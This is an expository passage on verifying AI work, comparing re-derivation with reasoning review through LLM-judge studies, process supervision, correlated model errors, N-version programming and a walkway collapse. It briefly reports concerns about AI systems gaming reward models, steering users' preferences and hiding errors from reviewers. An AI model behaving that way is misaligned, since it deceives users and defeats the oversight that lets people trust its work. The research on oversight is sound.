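The same trial found that the doctor's answer could also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer, and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI had been instructed to disregard the doctor's input. Everett and colleagues did this analysis after the trial, on a small sample, but the difference is large.

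Hiding the maker's answer therefore seems sensible for AI checkers too, although it may not be enough. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that check their own answers to questions about medical images. When a model solved a question again without seeing its original wrong answer, the new answer was compatible with the original error 79.0% of the time. In those cases, the main problem was that the model made the same mistake again, rather than anchoring. Whether makers and checkers generally make the same mistakes is a separate question.

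*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on when solving first helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing test. Six language models answered all 200, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the same answers.

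Each judge graded answers with no reference answer, with its own answer to the question, and with one written by a human expert. Using its own answer means the judge has to solve the question first, but this is not pure re-derivation because the judge also reads the answer it is grading. A judge with no reference, told only to grade, may well work out part of the problem too, which *Variation in Verification* (2025) counts as generating a solution.

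The researchers measured how well the judges agreed with the experts using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a κ of 0.30 corresponds to agreement on 65% of cases, and a κ of 0.86 to 93%. The results below are for GPT-4o, the model that answered the finance questions best.

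| GPT-4o's task | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct one of two answers | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pick the correct one of two answers | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade a single answer | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grade a single answer | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o graded answers much better on questions it could answer itself. It also graded the other questions well once it had the expert's answer, so the problem was that it lacked the solution rather than that those questions were harder to grade.

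Solving the question first helped GPT-4o as a judge when its solution was right and seems to have hurt when it was wrong. The evidence for harm is weaker because the margins of error around 0.30 and 0.16 overlap. Solving first also had inconsistent effects when judges graded single answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, another judge, using its own answer led to slightly lower agreement on questions the model could answer and slightly higher agreement on questions it could not.

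To test the effect of wrong references, the researchers had people edit the experts' answers to make them plausible but incorrect. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average κ was 0.69 when they had the experts' answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the altered answers. References written by GPT-4o that humans had confirmed as correct gave 0.61, so being correct mattered more than having a human author. A checker that solves the problem first has no such confirmation of its answer. It may reject good work because of its own mistake, and it can't tell on its own which questions it got wrong.

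Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for the 40 questions from the existing test, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

These judges were mostly models from 2024, but newer models can also fail when they lack the information needed to check an answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) concerns questions about solar-cell research whose answers are statistics computed from a dataset. Without the answer key, Claude Opus accepted 11.1% of wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of correct ones, because it had no way to verify the statistics. With the key, Qwen3-14B, a small model, accepted 10.3% of wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of correct ones.

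A reference also works best when there is only one acceptable answer. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. But when the judge checked summaries for errors, a reference summary led it to object to more correct sentences, though whether the increase was statistically significant depended on the scoring method. Two good summaries, like two correct programs, can differ in almost every line, so a checker learns little by writing its own and comparing the wording.

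### What agreement is worth

A maker and a checker can derive the same result and both be wrong. Their agreement is stronger evidence that the result is correct when the checker was less likely to arrive at the same wrong answer.

Let *p* be the probability that the maker is right, and *a* the probability that the checker gets the right answer in those cases. Let *q* be the probability that, when the maker is wrong, the checker gets the same wrong answer. If the checker accepts only matching results, then

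*probability that an accepted result is correct* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The checker's miss rate is *q* and the false alarm rate is 1 − *a*. Suppose the maker is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the checker has an 80% chance of getting each of those right. The checker accepts 720 of the correct results and rejects 180.

| How often the checker repeats the maker's wrong answer | Wrong results accepted, out of 100 | Share of accepted results that are correct |
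|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 99.7% |
| 20% | 20 | 97.3% |
| 79% | 79 | 90.1% |

The 2% row might describe a numerical problem with many possible wrong answers and two people whose mistakes are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are both wrong must agree, so a checker with a 20% error rate accepts 20 of the 100 wrong results. The 79% row uses a figure from *Verification Mirage* for illustration. In that row, agreement raises confidence only from 90% to 90.1%, and the checker still raises 180 false alarms.

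A checker can therefore catch an error without knowing the right answer, as long as it doesn't reach the same wrong answer. But someone has to sort out the disagreements, and a weak checker produces many of them. If the checker could solve only one in ten of these problems, the miss rate might be close to zero, but the checker would reject 810 of the 900 correct results, too many for the check to be practical.

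Supporters of re-derivation accept both limits. Nyarfadi warns that AI systems can agree and still be wrong, because they may share training data and misconceptions, and also wants testing and inspection of the sources. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge should be trusted only if it can answer the question itself or has a correct reference answer.

This second condition matters greatly for human oversight because AI systems can produce work that the people approving it could not have done. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to confirm independently. A person who cannot re-derive the result may approve it with little scrutiny, unless they have a way to judge the reasoning without being able to solve the problem.

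## The case for reviewing the stated reasoning

People can often follow an argument they could not have found. A proof may take a mathematician years to write and a graduate student a week to check. Supporters of reasoning review argue that the same holds for much AI work, so a less capable reviewer can oversee a more capable AI. Reading the steps also shows where an error lies and can reveal that a correct answer rests on a bad argument.

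### Why checking can be easier than solving

Suppose the brief asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. The maker can divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn until the 23rd prime, 83, goes in exactly and gives the other factor, 97. A checker who receives the answer 83 × 97 needs only one multiplication. If the product had two more digits, the maker would have about ten times as many possible divisors to try, but the checker's multiplication would be only slightly longer.

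Checking an argument can also be easier than constructing one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes solving a problem as constructing a valid chain of deductions from the starting point to the conclusion, and checking as testing whether a given chain is valid. If a proof has ten steps and there are five plausible moves at each, the maker faces 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible chains, while the reviewer has ten steps to examine. Good makers don't search blindly, so the real difference is smaller, but they still have to find the direction that the reviewer is given.

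This advantage exists only when there are steps to follow. If the maker states the year a bridge opened, the checker has to know the year or look it up, just as the maker did. The evidence is mixed on whether language models recognise facts better than they recall them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses earlier work that found recognition no better than recall on a set of factual questions, and suggests that this may reflect how heavily the training data covered those facts.

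The advantage also disappears when the maker claims to have overlooked nothing. Suppose the maker reports that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself. This is true, but a checker who has only the maker's word must try all 24 primes up to 89, which repeats the maker's entire job. Mathematicians can write short proofs that a number is prime, but a report that a search found no factors is not such a proof.

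The same problem arises when a checker needs a list of everything that would count as acceptable work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that research usually finds checking easier than producing, but that this advantage does not extend to writing the specification for the check. Writing such a list is the same kind of work as the maker's, and anything left out will affect every later check.

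### Right answers with wrong steps

Language models can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, as the floor-beam designer did when his two mistakes cancelled out. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models at DeepMind on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? One model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, then wrote the nonsensical statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", doubled the number and gave the correct answer, 12.

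The researchers chose that example because it was bad, but they also had people check 200 solutions from each of several models for wrong steps. All of these solutions had correct final answers. The table compares a model that learned only from final answers with one that learned from worked solutions.

| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with at least one wrong step |
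|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

A checker who compared only final answers would rate these models almost equally, because the difference shows up only in the steps. The readers often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. For the model that learned from final answers, the share with a wrong step was 7.9% if both readers had to find one and 31.7% if one reader was enough. The ranges for the two models overlap heavily, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

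Uesato and colleagues suggest judging work by its outcome when a reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists, and by its steps otherwise. For example, a pupil learning arithmetic needs a correct explanation as well as a correct answer.

### Training models on step-by-step judgements

These experiments were also an early test of *process supervision*, in which a model learns from judgements of each step, rather than only from whether the final answer is right, as in *outcome supervision*. Either method can train a *reward model*, which scores other models' work and so can serve as an AI verifier.

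For process supervision, Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. They then used reward models to choose among many solutions from a model trained on worked examples. The share of correct answers with a wrong step fell from 11.4% to 3.5% with a process-supervised reward model and to 4.4% with an outcome-supervised one. The outcome-supervised reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions agreed with those labels only 77% of the time and with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was simpler to learn than working out the answer. This supports the idea that checking is easier than solving, although they warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

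Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, took process supervision much further at OpenAI, with about 800,000 human judgements of steps in 75,000 solutions. Their reward model estimates the probability *p* that each step is correct, then multiplies these together:

*score* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

When a solution's score is the product of each step's estimated probability of being correct, ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. Nine steps at 99% and one at 20% give about 18%, and the reader can see from the 20% which step to check. Outcome supervision doesn't locate the error during training, because its labels show that a solution failed but not where.

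The researchers then had a model write 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent American exams, and compared three ways of choosing one solution per question. The table shows the share of questions for which each method chose a correct answer. AP exams test high-school students on college-level material, and the AMC is a mathematics competition.

| Exam | Most common answer | Outcome-supervised reward model | Process-supervised reward model |
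|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10/12 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All questions | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Having the model solve a question 100 times and taking the most common answer is a crude form of re-derivation. Reviewing the steps did better on every exam. On at least a fifth of the AMC questions, a correct answer was among the 100 but was not the most common, so taking the most common answer would have missed it. However, a separate solver would be a fairer test of re-derivation, because all 100 attempts came from the same model, which could repeat a mistake.

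The two reward models had also learned from different sets of solutions. A smaller experiment removed this difference, and process supervision still performed better at every amount of training data tested.

Lightman and colleagues also make a safety argument. Process supervision rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision rewards whatever scores well on the chosen measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun had argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that process supervision would help avoid catastrophes caused by AI systems that game such measures. They had in mind tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research.

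Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction. It could do well by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences doesn't increase the assistant's reward.

Human judgements of steps are expensive, and much of the later work tries to do without them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a move from human labels to automatically constructed ones, and recently to verifiers trained using formal verification tools. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains step-by-step verifiers without known correct answers. One version of the verifier writes out its reasons before giving a verdict on each step, so a person can check those reasons.

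The safety argument depends on the quality of the judge that scores the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained against a step-scoring reward model can exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks that are accurate, easy to run and hard to game exist only in formal settings, such as checking proofs, running programs and applying the rules of games. Even without gaming, an imperfect judge limits the benefit of choosing among many solutions. In a simulation where the judge's scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality, picking the judge's top-scoring candidate out of 4,096 gave only half the improvement a perfect judge would have given.

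### Marking olympiad proofs line by line

A strong AI reviewer can now judge a single logical step almost perfectly. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), GPT-5.5 agreed with formal logic software on 1,952 of 1,957 steps. But this was an easier test than long proofs by strong models would be, because a small, older model had written the steps and the reviewer only had to judge each one locally.

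*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most ask for a proof or another open-ended answer that a checker can't compare with an answer key. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in all.

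Mathematicians, most of them with advanced degrees, then marked every step. They had the official solutions, and each set of marks went through three rounds of review. A step passed only if it was correct and sufficiently justified, and any step that relied on an earlier mistake failed. The marking took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. They marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct in every step.

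Each of the three models graded its own solutions, and the share of steps on which it agreed with the human verdicts was larger than the share it had written correctly. This held for all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the best solvers.

The comparison is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose 7 of a solution's 10 steps are correct. A reviewer who approves everything also agrees with the humans on 7 steps, so the two rates are equal before the reviewer has done any work. In general,

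*verification rate* − *solve rate* = (*wrong steps caught* − *correct steps rejected*) / *all steps*

The finding therefore means that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. This is useful, but a model that catches a few errors and seldom objects to anything would pass the same test. Because each model checked its own work, the comparison also doesn't show that a weak checker can oversee a strong maker.

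The researchers also tested 29 verifiers on all the solutions. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps. For four others, the published scores imply the following miss rates and false alarm rates.

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 2% |

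The weak verifiers approved nearly everything. The verifiers' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may need some minimum problem-solving ability. Claude Sonnet 4 caught errors in its own solutions more easily than in those of the two stronger makers. These results support review by a checker of similar ability to the maker, but give little support to review by a much weaker one.

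How the reviewer worked also mattered. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a verdict on every step, instead of only the location of the first error, its score for finding that error rose from 52.5 to 62.8 out of 100, though some weaker models got worse. One careful review of a long argument also seems to help more than several quick ones. More thinking time helped the three models tested, but for one of them, a majority vote of several quick reviews hardly helped.

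These were models from 2024 and 2025, but later tests of proof checking show the same weakness. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes a stricter scoring that also requires a verifier's reasons and the location it gives for an error to match the experts' marks. By that standard, gpt-oss-120b accepted over 95% of valid proofs but correctly rejected only 32% of invalid ones. GPT-5.2 rejected 65% of the invalid proofs, but only about 51% when the explanation also had to be right, which shows that a reviewer, like a maker, can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

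A stricter starting assumption may help. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has an AI reviewer treat every step as unproven until it can fill in the details. On a set of 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged, the reviewer failed to verify only 3 of the valid ones. It had more difficulty with invalid proofs that presented unfamiliar false results in a rigorous style. Filling in the details means working out part of the argument again, so this method is partly re-derivation.

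### Instructing the reviewer not to solve the problem

A reviewer can also try to avoid re-derivation altogether. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that tells a verifier to inspect the given solution step by step and not to re-solve the problem, "unless a single local derivation is trivially needed". The verifier must not write its own full solution, even if the reasoning is wrong or incomplete.

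A plausible reason for this is that a judge that keeps to the maker's argument avoids being misled by its own wrong solution, as GPT-4o seems to have been. But the prompt belongs to one of the ordinary methods that Zhang and colleagues used as baselines for their own verifier. They did not test the prompt without this instruction, so it illustrates the approach but isn't evidence that the approach works.

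Their own verifier combines two reviewers. A forward reviewer starts from the problem and checks whether each step is enough to justify the next. A backward reviewer starts from the final answer and works out what must be true for it to hold, which can expose a condition in the problem that the solution ignored. For the floor beam, the backward reviewer would start from 45 kN·m, find that it depends on a span of 6 metres, and look for that figure in the brief. Both reviewers first list what they will check, and they can run short computer programs to test calculations.

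The researchers built this verifier on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and had it choose among 128 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B to each of 500 competition problems. It picked a correct solution for 79.0% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for Qwen3-4B as an ordinary judge and 55.4% for an outcome-supervised reward model more than ten times larger. The verifier still reached 77.4% without running programs, so most of the gain came from its training and its way of checking. It used about three times as much text and time as the ordinary judge.

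The verifier's comments also helped the maker, Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 81% to 94.6% after one round of feedback. A checker who reports only that two answers differ can't offer such comments. The verifier, Qwen3-4B, is the smaller model, but it belongs to a later generation and is probably better at math, so the result isn't clear evidence that a weak checker can oversee a stronger maker.

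### Judging the work and judging its source

Process supervision treats the written steps as the process. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word "process" differently in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and he asks how people could evaluate it if AI did the work. He calls an evaluation "output-focused" to the extent that it examines what a process produced, and "process-focused" to the extent that it examines the process itself.

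Carlsmith illustrates the difference between output-focused and process-focused evaluation with a textbook on string theory. Reading the book and trying to understand its claims is output-focused, while considering its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it is process-focused. Reading a proof to see whether it holds is therefore output-focused in Carlsmith's terms, although Lightman and colleagues would call feedback on its steps process supervision. For AI, process-focused evidence includes how a model behaves on problems that people can check, and findings from tools that show what it is trying to do.

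Carlsmith points out that most real evaluations mix the two. For example, a manager may be able to find an employee's innocent bugs but not ones the employee has deliberately hidden. Reading the code can still be enough if the manager has good reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any. Reviewing reasoning therefore relies on knowing something about who or what produced it, which is harder for an AI model than for a colleague. Part of the difficulty is knowing whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

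He also doubts that dividing work into small steps will always let weaker checkers judge it. A huge team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if each person checked only a small part, because someone has to understand enough of the subject to know whether a step is legitimate.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or check by formal methods, and notes that humans have a decent record of judging whether mathematics is correct. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts about the distant future, where people can only think about the arguments and debate them. Deriving a result again helps little there, because two competent people often reach different conclusions and have no known correct answer to check them against. Reviewing the reasoning may be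 the only check available, even though people have a weak record at it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less hopeful about alignment research as a whole. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that it involves many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They therefore expect research done by AI to contain errors that reviewers don't detect, even if no model is trying to deceive them.

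One commenter in the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sometimes asks a language model whether an analysis is missing a key idea. If the answer includes one, the commenter can usually check whether it belongs in the analysis. If the answer is that the analysis looks good, there is nothing to check, just as there was nothing to multiply when the maker reported that 8,053 had no factors.

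## Do the maker and the checker make the same mistakes?

*Collapse of the Ramsgate Walkway* (Chapman, 1998) attributes the collapse of a raised ferry walkway at Ramsgate, Kent, to similar conceptual misunderstandings by its designers and its independent checkers. The walkway was four months old when it fell about 30 feet on 14 September 1994, while passengers were boarding. Six people died and seven were seriously injured.

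Two Swedish companies had designed, built and installed the walkway. Lloyd's Register of Shipping, which certifies ships and marine equipment, had given it a safety certificate. Four sliding feet were meant to hold the walkway in place while letting it move with the wind, tides and waves. According to The Independent's *Ferry walkway disaster blamed on inept design* (1997), the prosecution told the jury that the walkway was too rigid and its feet too small for the loads. Poor welding made it fail sooner.

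Rigidity matters because a stiff structure can't settle onto an uneven surface, which is why a stiff table rocks. Suppose a stiff rectangular walkway weighs 200 kN and has a foot at each corner. On a flat surface, each foot carries 50 kN. If the surface twists until one foot lifts, the weight balances on the two feet next to it, which carry 100 kN each. A designer who assumes every foot always carries a quarter of the weight will make the feet half as strong as they need to be.

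A checker who pictures the walkway the same way will also get 50 kN, even without seeing the designer's calculations. A reviewer who reads the line "200/4 = 50 kN per foot" will find nothing wrong with it. The example is much simpler than the real walkway, but it shows how both kinds of check can miss a misunderstanding even when everyone's arithmetic is right.

Streeter (1997) reported in *pounds 1.7m fines after ferry walkway tragedy* that the judge found "gross errors" of design by the Swedish companies and "gross negligence" at Lloyd's Register. The judge fined the Swedish companies £1 million, Lloyd's Register £500,000 and the port £200,000, a record total at the time. Lloyd's Register had pleaded guilty, and the conviction was its first in a criminal case in 237 years.

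The port had denied the charge. According to Chapman, the main question for the jury was whether a port operator is responsible for the mistakes of its engineering advisers and suppliers. The jury convicted the port even though it had relied on a design and a certificate from outside specialists. The judge put the port's share of the blame well below that of the others.

A 1998 parliamentary answer in Hansard confirmed that the port and Lloyd's Register had paid, but not the Swedish companies, which had no assets in Britain to seize. The Swedish companies later went into liquidation and never paid, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE fines unenforceable abroad*.

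In *Linkspans and walkways*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator that brought the prosecution, now suggests that anyone planning such a structure ask whether the designers have identified parts whose failure would be critical because the load has no other path, and whether they have considered backups such as safety chains. A chain that can hold the walkway after a foot breaks is useful even if the designer and the checker have both misunderstood the feet.

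### Why hard tasks defeat both

Two people can fail on the same tasks without sharing a misconception, because some tasks are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) works out the consequences for systems that run several programs for the same job, so that the others can cover for one that fails. The model applies equally well to a maker and a checker who each solve the same problem.

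Pick a worker at random from some pool, such as all qualified bridge engineers, and give them task *x*. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that they get it wrong. If a second worker from the same pool does the task without any contact with the first, the probability that both get it wrong is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all tasks gives

*probability that both fail* = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over tasks, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies from task to task. If failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])², the average failure rate squared. Variance can't be negative, so the true probability is at least this high, and it is higher unless every task is equally hard.

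Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard, and that two workers each have a 1% chance of failing an easy task and a 41% chance of failing a hard one. Each worker's average failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. The probability that both fail the same task is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.69%, nearly seven times the 0.25% we would expect if their failures were independent.

| Out of 10,000 tasks | If failures were independent | With easy and hard tasks |
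|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,169 |
| Only the maker wrong | 475 | 331 |
| Only the checker wrong | 475 | 331 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 169 |

This happens because a maker's failure is evidence that the task was hard. The hard tenth of the tasks produces 410 of the maker's 500 errors, and the checker has a 41% chance of failing on each of those tasks. Across all the tasks that the maker got wrong, the checker fails on 34%. Anyone who tested this checker on a random sample of tasks would find it 95% reliable and could easily assume that it would catch 95% of the maker's errors.

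The correlation also makes the check look better than it is. If each task has only one possible wrong answer, the two workers disagree 662 times in the right-hand column and 950 times in the left. A manager who judged the check by how few disagreements it produced would prefer the arrangement in the right-hand column, which lets through nearly seven times as many errors.

In the worst case, all workers fail on the same tasks. With the same 5% average failure rate, both workers fail together on 5% of tasks, and the second worker catches nothing. Running the same AI model twice can come close to this. If a model gives the same answer every time, its second answer provides no new information, even if the model can't see the first.

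A checker who uses a different method can do better. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the model to workers who use different methods, and shows that this diversity lowers the probability of failing together. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities for methods A and B, then

*probability that both fail* = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

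The covariance, Cov, is positive when tasks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are still hard for each method, but none are hard for both. Out of 10,000 tasks, 1,000 are hard only for A, 1,000 only for B, and 8,000 are easy for both. There are then about 9 tasks on which both methods fail, fewer than the 25 expected if their failures were independent. This supports Florida's requirement that a bridge's checker use different programs and processes from the designer's.

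### How good a reviewer has to be

Re-derivation lets an error through only if the checker gets the same wrong answer as the maker. Let *m* be the probability that two wrong answers to the same task match, and assume for simplicity that *m* is the same for every task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, re-derivation then accepts wrong results in *m* × 1.69% of all jobs.

Reasoning review faces the same maker, who is wrong in 5% of jobs. If the reviewer's miss rate is *r*, wrong results get through in *r* × 5% of jobs. Review therefore lets fewer errors through when

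*r* < *m* × 1.69/5 ≈ 0.34*m*

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers must match, so *m* is 1 and the reviewer needs a miss rate below 34% to beat re-derivation. If wrong answers match 60% of the time, the limit is 20%. If the maker and checker failed independently, the limits would be only 5% and 3%. A mediocre reviewer can therefore beat re-derivation when the maker and checker tend to fail on the same tasks, but would be unlikely to if their failures were unrelated.

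The reviewer's miss rate must be measured on a realistic mix of errors. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. A test with equal numbers of errors from each would give a miss rate of 25%, below the 34% limit. But 82% of the maker's errors are on hard tasks, so the miss rate in practice would be 0.18 × 10% + 0.82 × 40% = 34.6%, slightly above the limit. A reviewer, like a second solver, can do worse on hard tasks, and a test with too many easy errors will understate the miss rate.

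False alarms matter too. In 3.31% of all jobs, the maker is right and the checker who re-derives the result is wrong. Since the maker is right in 95% of jobs, the false alarm rate is about 3.5%. A reviewer who stays under the limit for missed errors but rejects 10% of sound work may still be the worse choice if objections take a long time to settle.

When the maker and the checker disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be wrong, because they come from the same pool. If wrong answers match only 60% of the time, the two will also disagree in about 68 of 10,000 jobs where both are wrong. Anyone who settles such a dispute by choosing one of the two answers will approve an error. They need to go back to the problem, or at least be willing to reject both answers.

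### Twenty-seven versions of the same program

Coinciding failures are a practical concern for software engineers who use *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system compares or votes on their outputs. Each team is re-deriving the others' work. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that its main drawback was cost, because N versions cost roughly N times as much as one.

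Supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate, suggested that combining versions that had not gone through the usual checking and testing might make software both cheaper and more reliable.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million test cases. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one version failed on substantially more inputs than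 independence would predict. Multiplying the versions' failure rates would therefore underestimate how often they fail together, even though the programmers worked separately.

Extra versions can still help. Les Hatton later argued that a developer who can afford several versions should write them, because the combination is likely to be more reliable than a single version even if the failures are correlated. The example with easy and hard tasks shows how both views can be partly right. If three workers vote and all wrong answers match, the majority is wrong on 3.7% of tasks, which is better than the 5% for one worker but much worse than the 0.7% for three independent workers.

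Voting can also increase errors. If 60% of workers fail a task, a majority vote of three will get it wrong about 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition for when several versions are better than one. The condition depends on how the failures cluster, which an average failure rate doesn't show.

Hatton's critics also questioned his assumption that the advantage of several versions over one would keep growing as the individual versions improved, though more slowly than if they failed independently. The critics used existing data, including Knight and Leveson's, to show that this assumption may be wrong. It could fail, for example, if better programmers remove the careless errors, which differ from person to person, and are left with the difficult ones that they share.

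Language models have made extra versions cheap, which weakens the old cost objection. *Reliability via N-version programming?* describes people experimenting with many programs from one specification. But different people wrote the 27 versions, whereas a developer today may get every version from one model, or from several models trained on similar text.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

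*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. This is the *m* of the earlier calculation. Because it ignores questions that either model got right, two models don't score highly just for being accurate.

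| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Matching expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Actual matching, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |

The expected figures differ because each Helm question has three wrong options, while most HuggingFace questions have nine. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would have by choosing at random.

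However, not all of the excess over chance is due to the models having something in common. People who write exam questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so even two people who had never met would match more often than chance. Some official answers may also be wrong. When they are, two good models will both get the right answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. Mistakes in the answer key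 could explain some of the increase with accuracy, but the same pattern appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions and their ratings were compared with people's.

Models from different suppliers may also not make independent mistakes. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two. Using one to check the other would have helped with almost none of those questions.

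The researchers then tested re-derivation directly by using one model as the judge and treating its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same provider, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

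The following invented figures show how this happens when a judge that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right assesses two models.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 760 |
| Only the model right | 40 | 140 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 96 | 36 |
| Model's true score | 600 | 900 |
| Score according to the judge | 656 | 796 |

The judge's score counts the questions that the judge and the model both get right, plus those where they give the same wrong answer. The stronger model gets 100 more questions right than the judge, but on this score it appears slightly worse than the judge. People who check a more capable AI by comparing its answers with their own would have the same problem, because many of the errors they recorded for the AI would be their own.

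*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure of similarity. It found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges are biased towards models similar to themselves. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must both be right on at least 80% of questions, so their raw agreement is a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes. The paper's measure therefore adjusts for accuracy, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident shared mistake from a near tie.

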